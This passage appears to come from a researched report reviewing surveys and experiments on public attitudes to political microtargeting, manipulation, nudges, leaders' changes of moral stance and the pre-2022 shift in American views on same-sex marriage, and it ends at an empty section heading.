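Political campaigns can use personal data to choose or word messages for small groups or individuals, a practice known as microtargeting. In autumn 2019, Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues asked just over 1,000 people in each of Germany, Great Britain and the United States about this practice (*Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online*, 2021).

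In Germany and Britain, 61% of people found personalised political advertising unacceptable, as did 51% of Americans. But between 77% and 89% in each country accepted personalised shopping recommendations, and almost the same proportions accepted them for films and music. Small majorities in Germany and Britain objected to personalised news front pages and social media news feeds, while about 60% of Americans accepted them.

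Each question about a service asked how acceptable it was for websites to collect and use data about the respondent and their past online activities for that service. If people had objected only to data collection, they should have objected to personalised shopping as well. They seem to have had a further objection to the use of their data for political purposes.

Kozyreva and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, but several are possible. A bad purchase mostly affects the buyer, whereas an election affects everyone. A rival party can't easily answer a message it never sees. People may also consider their politics private. In the survey, 71% of Germans, 59% of Britons and 49% of Americans thought it unacceptable to use information about political views to personalise advertising. Attitudes were similar on the left and the right, so the objection doesn't appear to come from one side that expected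 to lose from the practice.

The commercial uses of personalisation were the popular ones, which suggests that people don't reject advertising as such. But a shop's recommendation is a milder form of persuasion than many advertisements.

### What people call manipulation

Osman's *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice* let people supply their own examples, whereas the surveys so far asked about practices the researchers had chosen. In the first of three experiments, 399 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States described a typical situation in which they thought someone had used psychological research on the unconscious to manipulate behaviour.

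About 45% of the answers concerned marketing, which included sales techniques as well as advertising. Another 18% concerned research, 6% politics, 5% the media and 4% therapy. Of the 180 people who chose marketing, 106 named advertising itself, and 45% of those mentioned subliminal or similar methods. Roughly one person in eight therefore thought of hidden advertising without being specifically prompted.

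The question steered people towards such answers by asking about unconscious influence. It probably didn't make them think of open lies or threats, so the low figure for politics doesn't show that they thought politics was honest. The question also didn't ask whether the influence was wrong. Some of the examples were everyday sales methods, such as catchy jingles, "buy two, get one free" offers and supermarket displays at eye level. People who use "manipulation" this broadly may not think everything they call manipulation is wrong.

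They also didn't think this kind of manipulation left them powerless. In the second experiment, 198 people rated 16 such examples on several scales from 0 to 10. They judged purchases and votes made under these influences to be more a matter of free choice than of unconscious influence, but judged the reverse for hypnosis and psychological research. When 100 British people did the same task, the difference for purchases disappeared and the difference for votes was too small to be reliable. At most, then, people saw advertisers and campaigners as trying to bypass their judgement with limited success.

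A follow-up, *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*, found that people who thought about manipulation in general suspected it most in research and therapy, while those who thought about situations they had been in suspected it most in the media and marketing. This difference may partly reflect exposure, since most people encounter advertisements far more often than hypnotists.

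### Real political ads in August 2022

The most useful snapshot comes from a survey on 20 August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's release. *What makes online political ads unacceptable?* (Zhu, Dommett and Stafford, 2025) reports how people judged actual political ads, whereas most earlier polls had asked only about the practice in general. The researchers collected ads that parties, party leaders and outside campaign groups had placed on Facebook during the 2019 British general election, then recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

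Each participant saw four ads chosen at random and rated how acceptable the content was, from 1 ("definitely unacceptable") to 6 ("definitely acceptable"). After removing people who had failed attention checks or couldn't load the images, the researchers had 7,228 ratings of 2,375 ads from 1,807 people.

The mean score was 4.04, which corresponds to "slightly acceptable". The average rating was on the acceptable side for 1,596 of the ads (67%). But 1,507 ads (63%) were unacceptable to at least one viewer, even though a typical ad had only about three viewers. Only 137 ads were definitely acceptable to everyone who saw them, and only 40 were definitely unacceptable to everyone who saw them.

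People therefore disagreed a great deal about the same ads. Only about 11% of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between ads. The rest came from differences between viewers, from how particular viewers reacted to particular ads, and from chance. This makes it hard to derive a list of forbidden messages from public opinion, because few of these ads would clearly belong on it.

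#### Decency, honesty and party

Participants also rated how legal, decent, honest and truthful each ad was. British regulators apply these four standards to commercial advertising but not to political ads. With the other ratings and the viewer's characteristics held constant, each extra point for decency was associated with 0.46 more points of acceptability, compared with 0.19 for truthfulness, 0.16 for honesty and 0.14 for legality.

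Decency had the largest effect, larger than those of honesty and truthfulness combined. This fits poorly with theories that explain illegitimate influence by deception alone, since many viewers seem to have objected to crude or vicious ads even when the ads were accurate. However, the same people gave all the ratings at the same time, and someone who dislikes an ad may mark it down on every scale. The figures therefore don't prove that making an ad more decent would make it more acceptable.

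Scores also varied with the party behind the ad, averaging 4.61 for Labour and 3.70 for the Conservatives. The sample had about twice as many Labour supporters as Conservative supporters, but Labour's ads still scored higher after the researchers weighted the answers to match the 2019 vote. In the same weighted analysis, Labour supporters marked Conservative ads down by 1.13 points, and Conservative supporters marked Labour ads down by 0.47.

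These penalties mostly disappeared once Zhu and colleagues accounted for the ratings for legality, decency, honesty and truthfulness. Only Conservative supporters still favoured their own party's ads, by 0.31 points. Party loyalty may matter little once people have judged an ad's honesty and decency, but it seems at least as likely that loyalty influences those judgements, so that people sincerely see the other side's ads as less honest. In that case, people could widely support a rule against dishonest persuasion but disagree about how it applies in nearly every case.

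#### Clearly political ads

Zhu and colleagues predicted that people would be more likely to find an ad unacceptable if they saw it as political. Instead, ads that viewers considered clearly political scored 0.098 points higher on acceptability than those they considered non-political or weren't sure about. The paper describes this as support for the hypothesis, but the result contradicts the hypothesis as worded.

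The effect is small, about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Facebook had classified every ad in the study as political, so the comparison is between obviously political ads and ads that some viewers didn't recognize as political. It doesn't show that people prefer political ads to commercial ones. People may be slightly more comfortable with persuasion when they can tell what it is, which would fit Susser and colleagues' view that hidden influence is worse than open influence, but the survey didn't test this explanation.

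#### Reasons for rejecting an ad

Participants who found an ad unacceptable chose up to three reasons from a list of 28. The most common was "manipulative", which at least one viewer chose for 37.9% of the 1,507 ads that anyone rejected. "Misleading" followed at 32.1%, "I dislike all political ads" at 30.0% and "fear-mongering" at 29.6%. For 23.2% of the rejected ads, at least one viewer disagreed with the message, and for 22.0% at least one disliked the group or person behind the ad.

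These figures count ads, not people, and "manipulative" was on the list of options, so they don't show how many people would have used the word unprompted. They do show that it was a common objection to real messages among the British public shortly before ChatGPT. But ordinary political dislike was also common, and some people may have used "manipulative" to express it.

Few people rejected an ad because they couldn't tell who was behind it. People complained about transparency of any kind for 29.3% of the rejected ads, and about content for 78.1%. Yet when people explained why an ad was acceptable, their three most common reasons were that it was clear who had placed it, that it was clear who had paid for it, and that the topic was suitable for political campaigning. People may expect openness about the sender and give credit for it, but not consider it enough to excuse a misleading message.

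### Rejecting the practice but accepting the ads

People were much less favourable in polls about political advertising in general. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2020 poll in which 54% of Americans wanted social media companies to allow no political ads, and a British poll in which 65% thought it unacceptable for a party to target undecided voters. Similarly, 61% of Britons told Kozyreva and colleagues that personalised political ads were unacceptable. These results make it seem odd that British viewers accepted two thirds of the ads they saw in 2022.

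Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how researchers ask the question, because people worry more about political advertising in the abstract than about real examples. Osman's results suggest a possible reason. When people are asked about advertising in general, they have to supply their own examples, and they may think of scandals or subliminal tricks, whereas the typical ad from the 2019 election was probably less dramatic.

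The questions also differed. Kozyreva and colleagues asked about the use of personal data, while Zhu and colleagues asked about an ad's content and didn't say whom the campaign had targeted. Someone could consistently accept a message about hospital funding but object to a party using her browsing history to decide whether to show it to her. Separating objections to content from objections to targeting requires an experiment that varies the targeting while keeping the ad the same.

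Scale may be another reason. A person can find each of four ads acceptable and still object to seeing thousands of such ads, or to the advantage they give to parties with more money. Ratings of single ads can't measure these objections.

It isn't obvious whether a snapshot of public values should follow people's general answers or their ratings of particular ads. The general answers could be views about how politics should work or reactions to a phrase with a bad reputation. The ratings are closer to real experience, but "acceptable" is a low standard. A viewer who calls an ad acceptable has agreed that a campaign may show it. She hasn't agreed that it would be a good reason to change her mind, still less her values, and none of these surveys asked her about that.

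### Who answered the surveys

All these researchers surveyed people online, and the choice of panel can change the result considerably. The mean on Pennycook and colleagues' original statements was 13 points higher on Mechanical Turk than in the more representative sample. That difference is more than three times the gap they found between Democrats and Republicans.

Other samples were unbalanced in ways that could have affected the results. Half of the people who gave Osman examples of manipulation were 28 or younger, and self-described liberals far outnumbered conservatives in each country. Kozyreva and colleagues surveyed nobody over 65, although they found that older people were generally less accepting of personalisation. Zhu and colleagues likewise found older viewers a little less accepting of political ads. People who regularly take paid surveys may also be more used to sharing data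 and seeing ads than the rest of the public, so online panels may overstate how much the public accepts.

Every respondent in these studies lived in Europe, North America or Australia. Weighting can correct for age, gender or past votes, but not for countries that were never surveyed. Even within Europe, Italians were more than twice as likely as Danes to approve of open health messages in cinemas, so there is little basis for assuming people in India or Nigeria would have given the same answers.

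## Experiments on how people judge an influence or a change of mind

Surveys can show that people dislike one influence more than another, but often not why, because the questions may differ in several ways, as those about cinema health messages did. In a vignette experiment, researchers avoid this problem by describing a short case and varying its details at random. Some people might read that a friend gave reasons for his advice and others that he gave none, while the rest of the story stays the same. Because chance decides who reads which version, the groups should be alike on average. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail must be the cause.

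The method measures reactions to a description, and people might react differently to the real thing. One detail can also imply others, so someone who reads that an adviser is a close friend will probably assume that he means well.

### Reasons and a shared outlook

Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, tested whether American respondents judged an influence differently depending on whether it came with reasons and whether its source shared the person's outlook. In one case, 403 people imagined that a man had swayed them to vote against re-electing their mayor. He either offered reasons or didn't, and he was either a close friend with the same worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview they didn't know.

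In another case, 428 people imagined a phone app, recommended by a local health centre, that strongly influenced what they ate. It either sent text messages giving reasons to eat healthily or flashed subliminal images of healthy food. Some people read that they used the centre regularly and were confident that its mission matched their interests, while others read that they had never used it and didn't know whether its mission matched their interests.

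Everyone rated how objectionable, manipulative and welcome the influence was, from 1 to 100. The table shows how many points each detail added or took off on average.

| Detail | Objectionable | Manipulative | Welcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting: reasons given | −30 | −18 | +26 |
| Voting: source shares outlook | −14 | −15 | +16 |
| App: reasons given | −14 | −22 | +8 |
| App: source shares outlook | −22 | −18 | +28 |

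Philosophical definitions of manipulation that focus on bypassing reason can explain why giving reasons helped, but not why a shared outlook helped, since an unexplained push is no more rational when it comes from a like-minded friend. In the app case, people even objected somewhat less to subliminal images from a centre they trusted than to reasons from a centre they didn't know, and found the images somewhat more welcome. But they didn't find the version of the app with subliminal images less manipulative, so some people may have recognised an influence as manipulative and welcomed it anyway.

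A close friend differs from an acquaintance in familiarity as well as outlook, so Niker and colleagues ran a follow-up with 382 people that varied the two separately. A shared worldview made the influence about 15 points less objectionable, and familiarity made it about 8 points less objectionable. The researchers suggest that people "preauthorise" certain sources, letting them influence decisions without examining each message. Joe, who would follow his church if it revised its teaching, has done something similar. The effect was no weaker among people with individualistic views, who might be expected to insist on making up their own minds.

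If people in 2022 thought this way, they cared about who or what changed their values, as well as how. Judging influence like this is easy to exploit, because a campaign or a piece of software can falsely appear to share someone's outlook.

The researchers dropped people who had misread their version, such as those who thought the acquaintance did share their worldview. This is a weakness because dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less alike. When the researchers kept everyone and used each person's own reading of the case instead, most of the results held, but reasons no longer made the app more welcome.

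The app case also shows that, four years before ChatGPT, people judging influence from a machine cared about much the same things as they did with a human adviser. But every version involved an app, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have objected less to a person doing the same thing. Participants may also have been judging the health centre more than the software. And the app could only send messages or images, so it couldn't answer objections as a chatbot can.

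### Judging the method or the side it serves

A shared outlook is close to political loyalty, so people may object to a method mainly when the other side uses it. Vliegenthart, Vrielink and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Citizens' Acceptance of Data-Driven Political Campaigning*, with 14,390 people in 25 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya and South Africa. They ran the survey in February 2023, slightly after the period this report covers, but chatbots had had little time to change people's views of campaign advertising.

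Each participant read three descriptions of a personalised ad from a national party. The party was either one the participant liked and had voted for or one they disliked and would never consider. It had either used social media activity to guess what "people like you" wanted to see, or combined social media, emailing behaviour, location and employment history to guess what the participant personally wanted to see. The ad was about climate change or immigration, and it ended by asking people either to vote or to vote only for that party.

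People then rated the ad on seven statements about its fairness, its tactics and its use of their data. The average score was 3.24 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint of 4. Scores were 0.20 points higher when the ad came from a party the reader liked, 0.07 lower when it was individually targeted, and 0.08 lower when it asked for a vote for the party. Ads on issues the reader considered very important scored 0.24 points higher than ads on issues they considered unimportant.

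The party therefore mattered more than the type of targeting, but neither mattered much. People rated the third ad they read 0.12 points lower than the first, whatever it contained. This drop, probably due to tiredness, was larger than the effect of individual targeting. On these estimates, even the most favourable combination, a liked party making a general call to vote on an issue the reader cares about, would average only about 3.5.

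So most of the disapproval applied to both sides. People may have disapproved of targeting, of political advertising or of parties in general. Every version described an ad that used personal data, so the experiment can't show how people would have judged the same ad without targeting. The difference between the two kinds of targeting was also fairly subtle, and Vliegenthart and colleagues suggest that neither may have seemed very invasive.

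Scores were lower in countries with stricter data protection laws. Individual targeting lowered scores by about 0.1 points in the countries with the strictest laws and made almost no difference in those with the weakest. Strict laws may make people more likely to object, or countries may have adopted them because people already objected.

Partisanship had a clearer effect in experiments on nudges in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, 2017). The researchers gave 462 American adults neutral descriptions of five nudges, such as enrolling people in a programme automatically while letting them opt out. Each description came with a randomly chosen example, such as getting more poor people to take up food stamps, a goal liberals tend to favour, or getting more high earners to claim a tax break, which conservatives tend to favour. The researchers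 told participants to set the example aside and rate the nudge as a general approach to policy.

People's ratings still depended on the politics of the example. Those who described themselves as very liberal rated nudges 0.62 standard deviations more favorably when the example was liberal than when it was conservative. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary, and 0.62 is a moderate difference.) Very conservative people rated nudges 0.26 standard deviations more favorably when the example was conservative. The scores included ratings of how ethical, coercive and manipulative a nudge was, so the same method could seem more manipulative because of the policy it served.

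The politician behind the policy may have a similar effect. Another 355 people read about a law on automatic enrolment in pension plans, which both the Bush and Obama administrations had enforced. Liberals liked automatic enrolment less when they read that the Bush administration had enforced the law, and conservatives liked it less when they read that the Obama administration had. This result is weaker, because it was only borderline significant and became less certain when the researchers included people who already knew the law. The bias also appeared among 107 senior government leaders and, less certainly, among 48 mayors.

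When the descriptions contained no partisan example or politician, however, liberals and conservatives rated nudges about equally and generally favourably. They seem to have held similar views of the methods but applied them differently. Some of those views were preferences about the methods themselves. People with libertarian attitudes liked nudges less even without an example. Tannenbaum and colleagues also cite surveys in which people preferred nudges to bans and mandates even when the bans and mandates served more popular goals.

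People therefore judge an influence by both its method and the side it supports. The method seems to affect their judgment more when the methods being compared are obviously different, as with a friend who gives reasons and one who gives none. People may rely more on who is using the method and why when the difference is subtle or the method is unfamiliar. This comparison is tentative because the experiments used different scales and cases.

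A snapshot could reduce partisan bias by recording people's views of methods described without party labels. But people asked about a method in the abstract may imagine an unusually bad example, as they may have done with political advertising. Showing people two examples of each method, one from each side, might work better. Tannenbaum and colleagues recommend something similar to policymakers who want people to discuss a nudge fairly.

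### Leaders who drop a moral stance

People also judge the person whose mind has changed. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) reports 15 experiments, with 5,552 participants, on how people judge leaders who abandon a moral position. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes one of these experiments, in which nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some read that the politician's reason was moral, such as justice, and others that it was practical, such as saving money. All then learned that the politician had changed sides.

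Politicians who had first given a moral reason for their position seemed more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support after changing it than those who had given a practical reason. In some versions, the politician explained that opposing the death penalty was still a matter of justice, because no one can be completely certain that a convicted person is guilty. Listeners could examine that argument, but it didn't remove the impression of hypocrisy. People who fully agreed with the new position also saw hypocrisy, though somewhat less of it.

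The leader fared a little better when the change followed a personally transformative event, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row. People saw the leader as more courageous but no less hypocritical. Blaming outside circumstances had a similar effect. If Miriam were a politician who had campaigned against assisted dying on moral grounds, voters might admire her for changing her position after nursing her father, but many would still call her a hypocrite.

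Kreps and colleagues conclude that ordinary people believe moral views should be stable. According to a University of Utah account by Adams, they found that people treat keeping a moral view as an obligation and turn against those who abandon that view.

Surprise may also explain this. Research described in Kellogg Insight's *surprising role of surprise in hypocrisy* suggests that a reversal is more surprising, and looks more hypocritical, when the person sounded more certain at first. Moral language often sounds certain, so people may have judged the leaders harshly for their tone as well as for breaking a commitment. One of the researchers advises, in SPSP's *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, that people who present themselves as open to rational argument will seem less hypocritical, though not blameless, when they change their minds. If so, a change of mind would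 hurt Miriam's reputation less than Joe's, because she presented herself as open to argument while he sounded certain.

### Signs of a sincere change

In *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, the philosopher Fritz (2023) argues that these experiments leave out details people normally use to tell a sincere change of mind from a false one. A sincere change isn't hypocritical, because hypocrisy depends partly on what someone really believes. To judge what a leader really believed, participants had only a few lines of text, sometimes with a stock photograph. They couldn't hear the leader's voice or watch the leader's face, and they had no long relationship with the leader.

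They also didn't know what the leader stood to gain, or whether the leader had often changed position before. Fritz gives the example of Joe Biden, who in June 2019 reversed his position on a ban on federal funding for most abortions within about a week, while seeking the Democratic nomination. Few people thought the change was sincere. A slow change that loses a leader votes should be more convincing. Some of the experiments told participants that up to two years had passed, but this may not mean much to someone who hasn't watched the leader during that time.

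This is a good reason not to assume that real leaders always face the same penalty. It explains less well why people judged the moral leaders more harshly than the practical ones, since participants lacked the same details about both. Perhaps those details matter more when a leader has made a moral claim, because people then have more reason to wonder whether it was ever sincere. An experiment could test this by telling participants that the leader lost something by changing their mind, such as an election, and seeing whether the gap closes.

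Better information might also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Fritz acknowledges that people detect lies correctly only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. But those tests mostly exclude the history and motives that Fritz thinks people need.

Fritz reports that the moral leaders seemed more hypocritical in all 15 experiments, and that the difference was statistically significant in 11. The evidence that they also seemed less effective was weaker, with a significant difference in only 5. The political scientist Margit Tavits, whose work Fritz cites, found a similar pattern in real elections. In her study of 23 democracies over 40 years, voters judged parties more harshly for changing position on matters of principle than on practical ones.

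Voters may dislike these changes because a leader who takes a moral stand has told them what to expect, so a reversal is rather like breaking a promise. Most private citizens have made no such promise, but there is some evidence that people are also wary of those who change their minds. In a 1979 experiment that Fritz describes, students thought a stranger whose survey answers had changed was less reliable, more indecisive and less well adjusted than one whose answers had stayed the same. The sample was small and unrepresentative, so the experiment only weakly supports a general rule.

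### When morality may override evidence

People expect moral commitments to resist change, and many also think a moral obligation can justify believing something the evidence doesn't support. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, asked 839 American adults about six situations in which the evidence supported one belief and a moral consideration favored another. In one, the police find cocaine in John's college room. John tells his old friend Adam that it isn't his and asks Adam to trust him, but Adam then learns that John has no roommate and has been seen with drug dealers.

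Participants estimated the probability that an impartial "advanced artificial intelligence" with all of Adam's information would assign to John's innocence, and then said what Adam himself ought to believe. Across the six cases, they judged that the evidence gave the hopeful belief a 31% chance of being true, but said that the person should put the chance at 41%. Just over half (53%) thought the person should be more optimistic than the evidence suggested.

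Some participants thought a moral reason changed how much evidence was enough to justify a belief. They allowed Adam to interpret the evidence more generously than an impartial observer would, perhaps because friends owe each other the benefit of the doubt. Others, about 17% of all participants, went further and recommended a belief outside the range they had said the evidence allowed. This was most common, at a third of participants, in the case of a newly married man who learns that 70% of similar marriages end in divorce.

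The results show that many people who value evidence make exceptions for loyalty, commitment and hope, but the answers depended on the case. On average, people didn't recommend ignoring statistics about women in medicine when guessing whether a particular woman was a surgeon or a nurse, though the researchers had expected they might. All six cases concern facts, such as whether a friend is guilty, rather than moral principles, so the results don't show that people would protect a principle from a good argument.

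### Openness in general, firmness in particular

Cusimano and Lombrozo also cite a survey in which 78% of people agreed, for example, that it was important to them to justify their beliefs with rational arguments and evidence. The average American likewise leaned towards openness on Pennycook and colleagues' scale. Yet people thought less of leaders who changed a moral position, even when the leaders gave an argument or described an experience that had changed their minds.

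One explanation is that people have factual beliefs in mind when they endorse openness and would answer differently about moral ones. That would fit the finding that people scored lower on the same scale when its statements mentioned "beliefs" instead of "opinions". Alternatively, people may accept that moral views can change but want the change to be difficult. Penalizing reversals discourages leaders from faking them. But as Fritz points out, it also encourages leaders who have genuinely changed their minds to hide it, so the public hears fewer honest accounts of why someone changed.

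Elections sharpen the conflict because they are supposed to make leaders respond to the public, but a leader who adopts a new moral position just as it becomes popular looks insincere. Voters may change their own minds during a campaign and still distrust a candidate who does the same.

Calling someone a hypocrite is also different from saying that their values changed illegitimately. A voter might think a senator was right to turn against the death penalty after meeting a condemned prisoner, but wrong to have sounded so certain before. None of these experiments asked people to make the two judgements separately, or compared an ordinary person whose moral view changed through argument with one whose view changed through advertising. So the preference for stable commitments could be about what leaders owe their voters, or about how anyone's values should change. An AI would have reason to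 be suspicious of Miriam's new view of assisted dying only if the preference applies to everyone.

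## How public values actually changed before 2022

American opinion on same-sex marriage is probably the best-studied large change in public values before ChatGPT. In 1996, 27% of Americans wanted such marriages to be legal, and in 2022, 71% did, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* (2017) compared the trend with hundreds of other attitudes in two long-running national surveys and found none that had changed more or faster. Views on abortion are more typical. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought a poor woman who couldn't afford more children should be able to have a legal abortion, and in 2016, 43.9% did.

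Support for a law isn't quite a value, since someone could come to favour same-sex marriage by applying an old belief in fairness to people she had previously overlooked. But moral judgements changed as well. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who thought that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. The case is therefore useful for studying which of the six sources change values in practice, regardless of which ones people say they accept.

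### Changed minds and new generations

Public opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Sociologists call this generational (or cohort) replacement. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, separated the two processes using 39,772 answers to the General Social Survey's question. They estimated how approval varied with the year of the survey and with the year of a person's birth, and then calculated:

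change within generations = yearly change among people born at the same time × years elapsed

change from replacement = difference in approval per year of birth × rise in the average year of birth

| Period | Within generations | From replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points | +8.2 points |

Opinion hardly moved before 1991 because, although each new generation was more accepting than the last, people already in the population were becoming slightly less so. After that, both trends moved opinion in the same direction, and changes within generations accounted for 78.9% of the shift between 2002 and 2018.

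These are net figures, so they leave out changes of opinion that cancelled each other out, and the method can't separate the effects of growing older from those of living through a particular period. Still, the general result looks solid. On same-sex marriage itself, earlier work by the sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed about a third of the change to cohort replacement. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020) likewise found, in a sample of 13,483 adults, that support rose mainly through change over time among people of all ages.

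Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* surveyed 1,501 adults in March 2013, and 14% said they had changed their minds to support same-sex marriage. Very few reported moving the other way, as nearly all of the 44% who were opposed said they always had been. When asked why they had changed their minds, 32% of the new supporters mentioned knowing someone who was gay, 25% said they had thought about it more or grown older, 18% said the world had changed and the shift was inevitable, and 18% said people should be free to choose what makes them happy.

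Knowing someone gay is experience, and the point about freedom is at least the conclusion of an argument. Going along with a changing world is harder to classify, because it may be a sensible response to other people's judgement or just conformity, and none of the six sources covers it. None of these common answers mentions a politician, an advertisement or a campaign, but that is weak evidence that these had no effect, since people may not notice them or may not want to admit to them.

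### How rarely adults change for good

To find out whether people's changes of mind last, researchers need a panel, which asks the same people the same questions repeatedly, rather than a survey that asks different people each time. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used General Social Survey panels conducted between 2006 and 2014, in which each person was interviewed three times, about two years apart.

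Their test relies on a simple idea. If a woman changes her mind for good between her first and second interviews, her second answer should predict her third better than her first answer does. If she only wavered, or misread the question, the two earlier answers should be equally good guides. The model is

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer],

where β measures how predictable people are overall, α is a constant, and φ measures lasting change. A φ of 0.5 means that people return to a settled view, and a φ close to 1 means that changes persist.

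For example, 2,259 people were asked in three interviews whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If all those changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer in the third interview by chance. In fact, 147 did, which is evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample.

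That question showed more lasting change than most. Of the 183 attitudes and behaviours Kiley and Vaisey examined, 75 showed no sign of it. For the majority, lasting change affected less than 1% of people, and it never affected more than 5%. A follow-up paper, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), applied a different statistical method to 536 sets of answers. Settled views were the better explanation for 71% of them and lasting change for 16%, while the rest were unclear.

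Gay rights were the striking exception, with signs of lasting change on all six questions. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that constant public attention made people unusually willing to reconsider. Support for legalising marijuana also grew substantially in these years, but mainly through generational replacement.

If a whole population moves in one direction by the same amount, the constant α absorbs the movement and it doesn't affect φ, so the test could miss part of a broad moral shift. Four years is also a short time, and *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer panels that people's attitudes and values do change after major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* partly reconciles the two sides by showing, across 609 survey items in five countries, that change within people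 is common but usually small. Small changes can still add up, since a net shift of 1% of the public every two years would come to about 10 points in two decades.

If adults mostly keep the values they had by the age of 20 or 30, much of what a snapshot records came from upbringing, school and the surrounding culture. The list of six sources doesn't fit this well, because it describes ways of influencing people who already have views. Children acquire values before they can judge who is influencing them or how.

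### Knowing someone gay

The people who told Pew that a gay friend or relative had changed their mind may have been right. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, surveyed the same 1,378 Americans in 2008, 2014 and 2016 and compared each person's answers over time. This rules out explanations based on fixed traits, such as the possibility that tolerant people both have more gay friends and support same-sex marriage.

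When people went from reporting no gay friends or relatives to reporting some, their estimated chance of supporting full marriage rights rose by more than 20 percentage points. Support also rose among people who gained qualifications, stopped calling themselves born-again Christians or went to church less often. Contact with gay friends or relatives made the largest contribution overall, because its effect was large and the share of people who knew they had such a friend or relative grew from 64.0% to 71.3%.

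Cause and effect could run the other way, since gay people may come out to friends who have already become more accepting. Lee and Mutz tested another model that allowed for this and still found an effect of contact. A bigger limitation is that everything they measured explained only about 4 points of a 13-point rise in support, or roughly 30%. Some of what it did explain also lies outside the six sources. For example, a person who drifts away from church may just be hearing an old message less often, without necessarily having met a new argument or had a new experience.

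### Arguments and stories on the doorstep

Field experiments, which randomly assign people to have real conversations, give firmer evidence of cause and effect. Some of the best test deep canvassing, in which campaigners visit people at home and talk with them about personal experiences as well as the issue. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested deep canvassing on attitudes to transgender people in Miami.

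The researchers first recruited 1,825 registered voters for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys. Canvassers then tried to visit all of them, to talk about either transgender people or, for comparison, recycling. 501 people came to the door. In the ten-minute or so conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion and showed a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked about a time when someone had judged the voter for being different, and encouraged the voter to see a parallel with transgender people's experiences.

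Afterwards, people rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly on a "feeling thermometer" scale than the comparison group did, and the difference remained three months later, when the surveys ended. American attitudes to gay men and lesbians took 14 years, from 1998 to 2012, to warm by 8.5 points on the same kind of scale.

Six weeks after the visits, Broockman and Kalla also showed everyone a real attack ad against laws protecting transgender people. Support for such a law fell in both groups, but by the three-month survey the ad's effect had worn off, while the effect of the conversations remained.

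Later experiments separated the arguments from the stories. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes canvassers discussing unauthorised immigrants with voters. In some conversations they used only arguments, while in others they used the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories and listened without judging. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Adding the stories reduced hostility by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. This is a small effect, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of tolerance to about the 53rd. Two experiments on attitudes to transgender people found effects of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations, so the much larger result from Miami may not be typical.

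None of these experiments concerned same-sex marriage. An earlier article in *Science* reported that canvassing could change minds on that issue, but the journal retracted it in 2015.

Argument by itself achieved nothing on these doorsteps, which is awkward if people in 2022 thought argument was a model of legitimate influence. Kalla and Broockman's explanation for the success of stories is more worrying still for anyone who defines manipulation as bypassing reason. They cite research in which people find stories less manipulative than arguments, argue back less and become absorbed in a way that makes them less critical. On the other hand, a true story from someone affected by a policy can tell the listener something she didn't know, much as Miriam learned something by nursing her father. The Miami canvassers also said which organisation they came from and finished by asking voters whether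 the conversation had changed their minds, and how, so voters could hardly have missed that someone was trying to persuade them.

### A weekend of deliberation

Deliberative polling is a better test of how much argument can change opinions than a ten-minute conversation with a campaigner. Organisers invite a random sample of the public to spend several days discussing policies in moderated groups, with balanced briefing papers and experts to question, and measure their opinions before and after.

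In 2019, America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to discuss five major issues over a long weekend. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group who answered the same questions but stayed at home. Before the event, Republicans and Democrats were extremely far apart on 26 of the proposals discussed. By the end they had moved closer on 22 of these, and the movement was statistically significant on 19. Participants also became less hostile to supporters of the other party.

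Personal contact mattered as well as argument. Conservative professionals talked with homeless people, and people on low incomes talked with company executives. The organisers noticed that attitudes shifted as participants learned how a proposal would affect others in the room. As in the doorstep conversations, reasons seem to have worked best when they were tied to a particular person.

According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants eventually returned to their old policy views, although they remained more likely to take part in civic life. The weekend's effects may have been shallow, or people's usual news, friends and party leaders may have pulled them back. In the second case, the views they returned to are not obviously more their own than the ones they reached after hearing both sides. Anyone measuring public values at a single point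 in time has to choose between these two sets of views, and people who use an ordinary opinion poll make that choice without noticing.

### Following a party

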